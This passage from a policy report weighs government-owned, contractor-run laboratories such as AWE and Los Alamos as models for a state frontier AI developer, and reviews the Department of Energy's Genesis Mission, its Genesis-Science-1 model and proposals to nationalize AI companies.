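| Owner of the sites | Ministry of Defence | Ministry of Defence |
| Employer and license holder | AWE plc | AWE plc |
| Owner of AWE plc | AWE Management Ltd | Defense secretary |
| Basis for running the sites | Management and operating contract | Management and operating contract |
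| Yearly profit or fee | About £70 million (2020, estimated) | £2.2 million (2024–25) |

AWE became a *non-departmental public body*, which the government owns or funds but does not run as part of a ministry. *No Go for GOCO*, published by the defense research institute RUSI, explains that the ministry could instead have made AWE an executive agency, which would have given the ministry closer control over AWE's daily spending. An agency's staff would normally have been civil servants. AWE's staff remained employees of a company, so Britain ended private control of the establishment without returning it to the civil service.

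The company also kept some freedom over pay. AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) says that the government exempted the company from the civil service's pay guidance so it could negotiate its own deals with the unions. In 2024–25 its chief executive received between £450,000 and £455,000, and one employee outside the board earned about £477,000. AWE still needs government approval for its yearly pay offers and must justify special terms for senior staff. A state-owned AI developer with the same status could pay more than the civil service, but it would probably need ministers' permission to match what AI companies offer.

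Public ownership brought new controls. The defense secretary can dismiss any director immediately. The chief executive is now personally responsible for the proper use of public money, and the National Audit Office audits the accounts. The ministry has also guaranteed AWE's older pension plan, which had a deficit of £97 million in March 2025.

The government took control of AWE and still kept outside experience on its board. For most of the time since the transfer, the board included Stephen Rottler, a former deputy director of Sandia who was also a director of Triad, the operator of Los Alamos. His term was due to end in December 2025, and AWE looked for another American to replace him.

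The cost of ending the contract is unclear. Reuters reported at the time that nobody knew whether the companies would receive compensation, though analysts thought some was likely. The contract had almost four years left, and the companies would have earned about another £260 million in that time if profits had stayed at their 2020 level. Any compensation would have reduced the government's saving.

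### AWE under state ownership

AWE has grown quickly as work on the new warhead has increased.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £1.82 billion | £2.15 billion |
| Staff, full-time equivalent | 7,751 | 9,238 |
| Planned milestones delivered | 85% | 94% |
| Average on-time delivery of orders | 78% | 89% |

These figures suggest that public ownership did not prevent AWE from hiring. Only about 6 percent of its staff left during the year, although it had 12 percent fewer people than it had forecast needing. The delivery figures are weaker evidence, because AWE helped set the milestones and reported its own results. It delivered 63 percent of its highest-priority orders, against a target of 85 percent. Its ten most critical pieces of equipment were available 62 percent of the time, partly because of furnace repairs and cooling problems. Most of this equipment trouble comes from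 old facilities the state took over from the consortium.

The company's internal auditors have been less positive, giving AWE a rating of "Limited Assurance" in each of the first four years of public ownership. The rating means they found significant weaknesses in some of its controls. They linked many of the problems to the move into the public sector, which requires clearer responsibilities and more documentation than AWE was used to. They rated its financial controls much higher. AWE had introduced those under private ownership in 2017, to comply with American law after Lockheed Martin took a controlling stake.

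In March 2025 the Office for Nuclear Regulation returned Aldermaston to routine safety supervision, citing better leadership, decision-making and internal checks. The site had spent about eight years under closer supervision while the consortium owned AWE and almost four more under the ministry. The regulator's decision is better evidence of improvement than AWE's own scores, but it does not show that the new owner caused the improvement, since AWE was also maintaining and dismantling old buildings.

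At least one worker has died in an accident, in July 2023, at a construction site run by the building company Balfour Beatty. The company pleaded not guilty to two safety charges in March 2026, according to ONR (2026), the regulator's report on AWE.

Relations with the staff have worsened. In November 2025, after a year of record recruitment, AWE announced a redundancy program as part of a reorganization. Prospect's members went on strike on March 12, 2026. That November about 70 workers began a separate strike over pay at Coulport, the Scottish depot that stores the warheads for Britain's submarines. Unite's *Strike action at Coulport naval base after workers reject pay offer* (2026) lists their employers as AWE, Babcock and Lockheed Martin, so the American company still does some work on the deterrent.

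The hardest construction work is still ahead. AWE plans new factories for plutonium and uranium components, and it is about to seek planning permission for a major expansion of Aldermaston. The ministry has bought 139 acres next to the site, according to *Billions to be spent on Britain's nuclear bomb factory* (2026) by the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. These projects will test whether direct ownership makes the ministry better at controlling costs. AWE still holds the licenses and the ministry still pays, but they no longer have to negotiate over a private company's profit.

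### Sellafield and the defense procurement agency

Britain had already removed a private consortium from Sellafield, its largest nuclear waste site. In 2008 a group of American, British and French companies took over Sellafield Ltd, the company that runs the site, on behalf of the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body. The authority ended the arrangement in 2016 and took direct ownership of the company. Ministers had decided that the work was too complex and uncertain for a contract that relied on shifting risk to the private sector.

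Eight years later, the National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) examined the site under public ownership. The head of the office acknowledged some progress but could not conclude that Sellafield was providing value for money, because large projects were still late and over budget (National Audit Office, *Sellafield nuclear site not yet achieving value for money*). Changing the owner did not make old nuclear buildings easier to replace at either Sellafield or AWE.

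The Ministry of Defence also tried to have a contractor run its weapons buying. In 2013 it invited companies to bid to run Defence Equipment and Support, which employed about 16,000 people to buy and maintain equipment for the armed forces. Supporters hoped that a private operator would bring in better managers and pay them more than the civil service could. One of the last two bidding teams withdrew that November, leaving only a group led by Bechtel. The defense secretary, Philip Hammond, abandoned the plan in December because he had no competing bid to compare with the Bechtel group's. He kept the organization in the public sector, gave it more freedom over pay and hiring, and brought in private companies to advise its managers.

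## Whether the model keeps private-sector agility

Supporters of contractor operation say it lets the government own a laboratory without making it as slow as a government agency. Glauthier and colleagues made a version of this claim in the 2015 Commission's report, writing that contractors give the government an exceptionally skilled workforce and good management practices, and let it move resources quickly into new research. These advantages need to be tested separately, because a laboratory can hire quickly but be slow to sign an agreement with a company.

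### Hiring and pay

An operator can hire and dismiss people without following civil service rules. In the early 1990s an expert panel considered whether a contractor should run the Army Research Laboratory. Its analysis, the National Academies' *GOCO ARL Option*, notes that some contractor-run laboratories removed a fixed percentage of their weaker performers each year to make room for new people. Operators can also design their own personnel programs. Sandia, for example, let employees leave to start or join a company and guaranteed them a job if they returned within two years. Nearly 140 people used the program between 1994 and 2008, and they started 44 companies.

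The Army study put the average salary of scientists and engineers at $70,000 under a contractor and $52,700 in the government. But it assumed a constant budget, so a contractor could afford 1,357 of them, while an improved government-run laboratory could afford 2,021. The panel thought the average mattered less than the freedom to pay a few exceptional people very well.

Since 2014, federal law has capped how much of a contractor employee's yearly pay the government will reimburse. The cap started at $487,000 and rises with wages, but leading AI researchers often earn far more. Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers they need. An operator can also pay more out of its fee, but at most laboratories the fee is too small to do this for many people.

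Contractors have more freedom over hiring and pay than laboratories staffed by civil servants, but the government can give its own laboratories some of the same freedom. In 1980 the Navy began testing broad pay bands and performance-based raises at two of its California laboratories, and in 1994 Congress let other military laboratories try similar systems. The laboratories reported that they could recruit and keep good staff more easily. Contractor status also does not speed up security clearances, which can take a year or longer.

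### Purchasing and federal rules

An operator buys equipment through its own purchasing system, which the Energy Department must approve. A National Academies panel said that government purchasing could require months of paperwork for even minor orders. But it warned that audits, salary caps and environmental rules had already eroded much of the freedom of the department's laboratories. The department had one field employee for every 28 laboratory employees.

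The best evidence on federal rules comes from the Kansas City Plant, a weapons factory operated by Honeywell. In 2006 NNSA let the plant replace many of the department's requirements with industry standards and company practices. Glauthier and colleagues report that requirements fell from about 160 to about 70 and that the federal oversight staff shrank from 55 to 38. The plant also saved more than $465,000 a year by relying on the city's fire department. A contractor had run the plant before the change as well, so contractor operation was not enough to keep federal rules out, and NNSA had to remove them.

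Kansas City was an easy case because its work was nonnuclear and resembled ordinary manufacturing. Reform went less well elsewhere. The laboratory directors considered 80 policies and chose 18 burdensome ones for the department to change, but the most controversial ones stayed in effect. In March 2013, the department also canceled a three-year reform program after one year because the break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant had stalled it. A laboratory with dangerous AI models would probably have as much trouble as Y-12 persuading officials to relax their rules.

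The case for faster purchasing is plausible, but it rests mainly on managers' accounts, not on measured delivery times.

### Agreements with companies

Companies can pay a laboratory for research or share the work under a *cooperative research and development agreement*. The Commission collected some figures on how long these arrangements take.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Department's approval of work for an outside customer, usual case | 2–4 weeks |
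| The same approval, difficult cases | Several months to a year |
| Extra time for any change to standard wording, by one laboratory's estimate | 3–4 months |
| Joining CalCharge, a group agreement at Lawrence Berkeley | As little as 6 weeks |

Contractor operation can slow the approval of cooperative agreements. An operator cannot take official action for the government, so both the laboratory and the department have to approve each agreement. The Army panel reported that this two-stage process had been widely criticized as slow. The Commission thought companies' lawyers caused at least as much of the delay as the department did. In extreme cases, one sentence held up a contract for more than a year.

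The department has tried to speed up contracting. Its fast-track program skips individual approvals only for agreements with standard terms, which were rarely slow before. A pilot program that began in 2011 offered companies a simpler contract. By May 2014 four laboratories had signed 73 of these contracts, worth more than $60 million, though companies could not use federal grants to pay for the work.

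Funding can affect partnerships with companies more than paperwork does. The number of cooperative agreements fell by 40 percent between 1996 and 2001, after Congress ended dedicated funding for them. Many companies withdrew when they learned they would have to pay all the research costs. On this evidence, contractor-run laboratories can handle routine agreements quickly, but they lack a private company's freedom to negotiate.

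### Moving people and money to new problems

An operator can reassign its staff, but the sponsor decides what most of the money is for, and moving funds between budget lines can take months. The main exception is research money that the director controls, known as laboratory directed research and development. Early work on the Human Genome Project at the weapons laboratories began with this money.

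Congress caps the charge that pays for this research, but the percentage can be misleading because the projects have had to pay a share of the laboratory's overhead since fiscal 2006. The following table applies the rules to $1 million of research funding at a laboratory whose overhead equals 80 percent of its direct costs.

| Rule | Maximum charge | Left for research after overhead |
|---|---|---|
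| Before fiscal 2006: 6%, no overhead | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| From fiscal 2006: 8%, with overhead | $80,000 | About $44,000 |
| From fiscal 2014: 6%, with overhead | $60,000 | About $33,000 |

Congress cut the research by about a quarter in 2006 while appearing to raise the limit, and a change in 2014 left little more than half the original amount. The Commission wanted to restore the earlier level. Congress later set a range of 5 to 7 percent for the weapons laboratories.

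The Department of Energy's *Report on Laboratory Directed Research and Development at the DOE National Laboratories* (2026) lists 2,649 projects costing $986 million in fiscal 2024. The 2024 edition gives $872 million for fiscal 2023, so spending rose 13 percent in a year.

The money also helps the laboratories recruit. It pays for unclassified research that new employees can do while they wait for a clearance. Between fiscal 2008 and 2012, it supported more than half of the postdoctoral researchers at Los Alamos and Sandia. Of those it supported, 49 percent at Los Alamos and 77 percent at Sandia went on to permanent jobs there.

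This is real flexibility, but on a small scale. The average project in fiscal 2024 cost about $372,000, which is enough to test an idea but not to train a frontier AI model. Directors may not use the money to get around a spending limit that Congress or the department has put on a program. This kind of fund also doesn't require a contractor. In 2008 Congress gave the directors of the military's own laboratories a similar power, although the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory has no such program.

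### Outside management and its cost

Parent organizations sometimes help in ways an agency could not easily match. The department requires Ames Laboratory in Iowa to collect payment in advance for the materials it supplies, so its operator, Iowa State University, extends the lab $200,000 of credit to cover customers who cannot pay early. Battelle paid for software that addressed privacy concerns about a body scanner developed at Pacific Northwest, and American airports now use the scanner widely. But the Commission found that the contracts did little to involve the parents beyond the managers they supplied. Caltech's failure to notice the trouble with JPL's Psyche mission in time is a more serious example of the same weakness.

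If private management made the laboratories leaner, they might have low *overhead*, the cost of things like administration and buildings that many projects share. The Commission put overhead at 58 percent of direct costs at the mainly civilian laboratories and 85 percent at the weapons laboratories, compared with 57 percent at leading research universities. Unlike the laboratories' rates, the university rate includes depreciation and interest on buildings, which add about 14.5 points, but a federal cap keeps about 5 points of administrative costs out of it. Adjusting for both would widen the gap between the laboratories and universities by about 10 points. The Commission still considered the civilian laboratories comparable with universities, partly because a university can spread some costs over teaching.

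Reiner Friedel, who managed work for NASA and the National Science Foundation at Los Alamos, objected that research sponsors care about the total price. In a letter included in the *Summary of Written Public Comments* of the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, he estimated that a sponsor paid 3.2 times a mid-level researcher's salary at Los Alamos but only about 2.0 times at five top universities. Los Alamos is especially expensive because it has to guard and maintain nuclear facilities. Neither comparison includes a company or a government-run laboratory, so neither can show whether contractor operation itself saves money.

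The government can also replace bad managers by replacing the operator, as NNSA did at Los Alamos. But Triad took over more than four years after the waste drum accident, which is too slow to count as agility.

### The government-run energy laboratory

The Commission judged that the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) had not consistently matched the research results or impact of the department's best laboratories. It recommended separating NETL's research from its other work and studying whether a contractor should run the research. It believed that contractor-run laboratories had closer ties to universities and recruited better people.

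NETL's other duties make this a poor test. Only about 10 percent of its funding supported its own research. The rest went to outside projects or to managing them, and the Commission itself thought this work distracted NETL's director. Until 2014, a partnership with nearby universities also raised the quality and number of NETL's research papers. Civil servants ran the laboratory throughout, so it could improve without a change of operator.

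Elected officials and unions feared that a reorganization would cost jobs. In letters to the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, union officials also complained that the commission had assumed the contractor model was better without showing why. They argued that companies shared information with NETL because they did not see the lab as a competitor, and that its federal staff could help review proposed regulations. They cited the lab's work on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as evidence that it could respond quickly.

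The unions also cited 41 R&D 100 awards since 2000, but fewer than half went to NETL's own research office. The unions had their members' jobs to protect, but their complaint about the Commission's reasoning was fair. The department has not converted the laboratory.

### Why the Army kept its laboratory

In 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended reforms to help military laboratories recruit scientists and adopt better business practices. It also saw advantages in having contractors run the laboratories. A federal commission examined that option again in 1991, and the Army panel studied it in detail soon afterward.

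The Army panel thought a contractor offered the best chance of outstanding research. It worried most that an outside organization would lose touch with the Army engineers who turn research into equipment. It expected that fewer than ten senior Army staff and a small contracting staff could oversee the laboratory. Los Alamos is larger and more dangerous, but its site office had 86 staff in 2014, which suggests how far oversight can grow.

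Conversion would have cost an estimated $85 million, most of it severance pay, which federal rules required even for employees whom the contractor hired immediately. The new laboratory would have needed two to two and a half years to start working reasonably well. The law also required the Pentagon to show Congress that it would save money before moving some kinds of work from civil servants to a contractor. The panel expected better research, not lower costs, and was unsure whether research was exempt from this requirement. It also expected objections from unions and from companies that feared losing work.

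By 2003 the Defense Department had not converted any of its laboratories, even as a trial. Officials and reformers blamed the cost, the law and political resistance. The new pay systems had also given some laboratories part of what they wanted from conversion. A private AI developer has no civil servants to move, so it would avoid the severance problem and much of the legal one.

### Private in name only

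A more skeptical view is that these laboratories are private in name only. Their operators follow many federal rules, and the government pays for most failures and nearly all the research. NCSES reports that business funding for research at federally funded centers fell from $209 million (1.1 percent of the total) in fiscal 2015 to $173 million (0.7 percent) in fiscal 2020.

Contractor-operated laboratories keep some flexibility. Their staff work under different employment rules from federal employees, and many laboratories have more than one federal customer. In fiscal 2013, agencies other than the Energy Department supplied 14 percent of the funding for the department's laboratories. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory received only about 20 percent of its money from the Office of Science, which oversees it. A laboratory with several customers has more choice of work, but nearly all the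 money still depends on Congress.

The Commission wanted to make the laboratories more like private companies by giving operators more freedom. In *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, the watchdog group POGO rejected the idea that excessive oversight was the main problem and doubted that the Commission's advice would improve the most troubled laboratories. The record at Los Alamos supports that objection, because NNSA tolerated a known breach of nuclear safety rules there for eight years.

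Contractor operation therefore preserves private employment much better than it preserves private incentives. A frontier AI developer that became such a laboratory could keep its own payroll, but it would lose the pressure to win over customers and investors, which probably accounts for much of its speed today.

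## What the national laboratories do in AI

No national laboratory has trained a frontier general-purpose AI model. The laboratories train smaller models for particular sciences and increasingly use AI companies' models. Since 2023 the Department of Energy has been trying to use its supercomputers, scientific data and staff to take a leading role in AI.

### From the 2023 report to the Genesis Mission

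In 2022 the laboratories held workshops on AI that drew more than 1,000 people, including some from universities and companies. The resulting report, *AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), recommended using AI to imitate slow simulations, design materials and automate experiments. It also proposed using scientific data to train *foundation models*, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The report came from senior laboratory staff, including Doug Kothe of the Exascale Computing Project, so the people recommending the program worked for its likely recipients.

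In July 2024 the department proposed a program called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which would prepare data, build computers, and develop and apply models. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorize $12 billion for it over five years, but Congress did not pass it. FASST never got beyond planning, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

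President Trump revived much of the idea on November 24, 2025, with an executive order creating the *Genesis Mission*, a program to build a shared AI platform for science across the laboratories. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the program.

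The order provided no money. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that a budget law passed that July had already provided $150 million for the department's scientific AI work and $115 million for NNSA's.

### What exists by December 2026

The order called for a platform combining supercomputers, secure cloud computing and scientific datasets, according to passages quoted in Lockwood's *The Genesis Mission*. Scientists would use it to train models and create *agents*, AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The department has since divided the work into several programs.

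| Part | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| American Science Cloud | Share models and data among laboratories and outside researchers | $40 million awarded to four laboratories |
| Transformational AI Models Consortium | Build scientific models and tools for research teams | $30 million awarded to Argonne |
| Research projects | Apply AI to problems such as fusion and reactor design | 297 projects selected |
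| Open models initiative | Produce models that anyone can download | First model announced |
| Genesis Mission Consortium | Bring in companies, universities and nonprofits | About 70 members |

The department has unveiled the platform, but much of the data is not ready for it. Gil said in November 2026 that preparing existing datasets for AI still needed a "huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

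The department chose the first 278 research projects in July 2026. The American Institute of Physics counted 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 of the 17 national laboratories among the participants. The largest award, for AI in nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total. The other projects average less than $1 million each.

In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Fermilab leads a project to design microchips for extreme conditions, and Berkeley leads one to run particle accelerators automatically. But organizations outside the laboratories lead many of the projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, is building a simulation of its fusion device, and the University of California San Diego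 is expanding a database of RNA structures fivefold.

*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies also pledged $2.4 billion in their own AI tools and computing credits that month, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. By late November the total was $2.5 billion. A laboratory cannot spend these pledges on staff or buildings, and providing the access may cost a company much less than it normally charges.

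### Who is building Genesis-Science-1

The department's main attempt at a large language model is Genesis-Science-1, announced in July 2026. It will be an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download the numbers that determine its behavior and run it on their own computers. The startup Arcee AI is doing most of the work to build it. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) gives the following division of work.

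| Task | Responsible |
|---|---|
| Obtain the computing power | Arcee |
| Prepare the training data and train the model | Arcee |
| Supply scientific data, software and records | Laboratories and other contributors |
| Choose representative research problems | Laboratories |
| Build practice environments from the laboratories' material | Arcee |
| Design tests and judge the scientific results | Laboratories |
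| Run the evaluations and release the model | Arcee |

The practice environments, which Arcee calls workbenches, reproduce the conditions of real research, where a scientist may inherit an old program, a half-finished simulation and contradictory records. The model has to decide what to try next, repair the code and recover when a run fails. Software around the model will record its actions so that another researcher can check them. People will still approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of computers, and the model will not have unrestricted access to the department's systems.

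The laboratories have practical reasons for wanting open weights. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that a laboratory may need to keep the same version of a model for years, adapt it to a narrow field and run it without depending on a company's online service. If a company changes or withdraws a model, scientists may be unable to repeat an analysis they did with it.

Arcee is small by the standards of frontier AI developers. All its 2025 models together cost about $20 million to build, including salaries, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). The largest has 400 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and uses 13 billion of them for each word or word fragment it processes. Genesis-Science-1 is supposed to have around a trillion parameters. Mark McQuade, Arcee's chief executive, has said that the company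 is trying to catch up with Chinese open-weight models, and that American companies' closed models are far ahead of the Chinese ones.

Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) promised a release "later this year." As of early December, Arcee had announced neither a release nor test results, so nobody outside the project can say how well the model performs. Data collection also started late. Arcee had expected the first applications by August 6, but the department did not announce the program until August 7 and moved the deadline to August 14. It expects further deadlines every three months, but contributions from those rounds may go into later models.

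Arcee spent less on its 2025 models than the $30 million Argonne received for its model consortium, so the department could have afforded to train a model of that size itself. It hired Arcee anyway, which suggests that it lacked a team with recent experience training such models or thought the company could do it faster.

The department has made a similar arrangement with another startup, Reflection AI. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection will supply models that the department can adapt to its own data, and in return will use the department's computers. Reflection had not released a frontier open-weight model when it made the agreement in May.

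### Models the laboratories have trained

The laboratories know how to train large models on their supercomputers. In 2023, Oak Ridge researchers used 3,072 of Frontier's processors to measure how efficiently the machine could train a trillion-parameter language model, but they did not train the model long enough to make it useful. Oak Ridge later built a weather and climate model with 113 billion parameters. AuroraGPT, an Argonne project to produce language models for science, began with a model of about 7 billion parameters.

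None of these is a frontier general-purpose model. A climate model cannot write software, and a language model with 7 billion parameters is far less capable than the best commercial ones. Training a frontier model on a laboratory's computer could also occupy most of the machine for months and displace the physicists, chemists and engineers Congress bought it for.

The laboratories have probably influenced AI more through data. Brookhaven started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind used the data bank to train AlphaFold, the protein model whose creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. The laboratories still have instruments and experimental records that AI companies cannot easily reproduce, and IFP considers this one of the government's clearest strengths.

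### Commercial models at the laboratories

Laboratory staff mostly rely on the leading companies for general-purpose AI. In February 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. That July, Livermore made Anthropic's model Claude available to about 10,000 employees.

Secret work requires a different arrangement, because staff cannot send classified information to a company's ordinary online service. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that HPE built with Nvidia chips. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network, where scientists from all three weapons laboratories could use the model. The laboratory controls the computer and the secret data, but it depends on OpenAI to develop the next model.

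The weapons laboratories also have knowledge that AI companies need. A company cannot easily test whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant information is classified. NNSA and its laboratories have worked with Anthropic on such tests since 2024. Together they built a filter to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and it was about 96 percent accurate in early testing. Those tests used artificial conversations, so the filter's accuracy in ordinary use could differ.

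### The new AI supercomputers

In October 2025 the department announced several supercomputers designed partly or mainly for AI.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main suppliers | AI processors | Planned date, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE, Oracle | AMD MI355X | 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | None given |
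| Mission | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2027 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | AMD MI430X | 2028 |

Mission is for classified weapons work, while the Oak Ridge and Argonne machines are for science and energy research.

The government usually owns a laboratory's equipment, but some of these machines come under a different arrangement. When the department announced its partnership with AMD, an official told Reuters that the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. This lets a laboratory get new processors without waiting for Congress to pay the full price, but it gives the companies a claim on the machines.

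The laboratories still need money to run the Lux, Equinox and Solstice supercomputers. The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new AI and quantum office, mainly to support these machines, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). It wanted to take the money from unspent funds for hydrogen projects. The House and the Senate rejected the request.

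### Computing power, electricity and spending

The laboratories' fastest computers are hard to compare with those of AI companies because people measure them in different ways. El Capitan's 1.8 exaflops is its score on the standard test, which uses the very precise arithmetic that physical simulations need. Nvidia advertised 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox combined. That is 0.02 exaflops for each of their 110,000 processors, which a Blackwell chip reaches only with very imprecise arithmetic and a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. Training a model would be much slower than the advertised figure implies.

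Electricity and the number of processors are better guides to scale, although processors differ in speed.

| | National laboratories | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 93 megawatts for El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora combined | More than 1,000 megawatts due in 2026 from one agreement between Anthropic and Google |
| AI processors | 100,000 planned for Solstice | Up to 1 million under the same agreement |
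| Money | $467.8 million proposed by the Senate for Genesis-related work in fiscal 2027 | Up to $205 billion in capital spending planned by Alphabet, Google's parent, for 2026 |

The 93 megawatts is the combined power the three machines drew in the TOP500 speed test, so it leaves out cooling and the laboratories' smaller computers. Solstice would narrow the gap. If each processor and its supporting equipment used about 2 kilowatts, the machine would need around 200 megawatts, more than twice the power of the three existing machines. That is only a fifth of the capacity in the Anthropic agreement, and Anthropic has other suppliers.

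The difference in money is much larger. Alphabet's figure, which Fortune reported in October 2026, comes to about $560 million a day, more than the Senate's proposed amount for Genesis. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Alphabet's spending covers all its businesses and the Senate's figure leaves out other agencies' funding and the companies' donations.

About 15 federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. The Defense Department alone expects to provide more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to AIP. But the commitments for 2027 depend on budgets that Congress had not passed by late November, and the agencies have their own uses for the money.

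Gil describes himself in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* as particularly vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers. IFP doubts that the department can close the gap by building its own machines and suggests it might do better by coordinating others' efforts and taking on risks that companies avoid.

### Whether Genesis is new money

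One complaint is that Genesis puts a new name on existing work. IFP found that most of its funding came from the department's regular budget or from the laboratories' discretionary research money, and that the mission's 26 scientific challenges came largely from existing projects. The first $320 million of awards, in December 2025, included some that the department had opened to applicants in 2024, before the mission existed.

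Another complaint is that Genesis takes money from other research. When the department created separate offices for AI and fusion in November 2025, a longtime observer quoted by the *Science* journalist Cho warned against abandoning "the rest of science." Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, later claimed that officials were cutting some physics programs by about a third to pay for the mission, although Congress had kept the Office of Science's total budget fairly steady. The company has no inside view of the budget, so its figure is weak evidence for the size of any cut.

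People suspect that one complaint or the other is right because the department's awards of December 2025 and July 2026 came to about $610 million, more than twice the $265 million that Congress had specifically added for AI. The rest had to come either from money Congress had provided for AI work already planned, which would make Genesis partly a new label, or from money for other purposes, which would mean that other research lost funding.

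*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says that Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was moving research funds to Genesis. He has also said that the mission is making good progress but that a lack of funding limits its impact. According to *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (Axios, 2026), he wants Congress to provide more money for research and to write the mission into law so that it can survive a change of administration.

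The administration's budget weakens his case, because AI tools are less useful to scientists who have lost their grants or instruments. For fiscal 2027 it proposed cutting the Office of Science by 13 percent, to $7.14 billion, with a 54 percent cut to biological and environmental research and even a 1 percent cut to the division that runs the department's civilian supercomputing research. In July, the White House's senior science adviser acknowledged that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

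As of late November, the department was still running on temporary funding due to expire on December 11. The Senate's $467.8 million proposal was less than 40 percent of the rejected request for the new office, though the two amounts cover different sets of programs.

### How anyone would know if it worked

The goal of doubling scientific productivity is hard to test because scientists have no agreed way to measure productivity. When Congress asked Gil how he would judge the mission, he listed its computing capacity, the size and quality of its datasets, its models' ability to solve problems, and how many scientists use them. Most of these measure what the program builds or how widely people use it, and both could increase without scientists making more discoveries.

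IFP also objected that 26 challenges were too many, since the Manhattan Project, to which the executive order compares Genesis, had one goal. The department's request for research proposals then listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the challenges. Choosing fewer would be politically difficult because each laboratory works on different problems and members of Congress want their own states' laboratories to benefit.

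Some of the challenges have targets that outsiders could check. The nuclear energy challenge, for example, aims to develop reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. Reactors take years to license and build, so the results will not be known for some time. IFP wants the department to set similar targets for other challenges and give Congress a clear spending plan before receiving more money.

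## Proposals to run a frontier AI developer as a national laboratory

The Genesis Mission brings AI into existing laboratories and leaves AI companies privately owned. The Hamiltonian Journal points out that the mission has no mechanism for combining the work of private developers. Several writers want the government to go further. They disagree about what a new laboratory would be for, and few describe contractor operation in any detail.

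### What the proposals would create

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandon them. They would split each company, turning research and product development into something like a national laboratory and the data centers into regulated utilities, perhaps with local or regional owners. The models would carry no paid promotion and would be trained only on properly licensed data.

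Schneier and Sanders cite the national laboratories as a precedent, but they call for government agencies and want researchers' pay to match the civil service. Their proposal is closer to the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory than to Los Alamos. Two months earlier, Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) described a milder "public option," a government model that would compete with private ones. Its example was Apertus, a Swiss public model that performs worse than the leading companies' models.

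The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department. Its staff would mainly study models that companies had already trained, measuring what they can do and looking for security weaknesses. They would also help write international standards and advise on export controls. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million, too little to train a frontier model.

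In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people in all cognitive areas. It suggested multiyear contracts with AI and cloud companies, which falls well short of nationalizing them.

Two later studies consider how a single national project might work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), produced for the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. It concludes that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee such a project, and suggests a consortium of FFRDCs as one way to do it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025) examines how to make a centralized project less dangerous, without taking a position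 on whether the government should centralize AI development.

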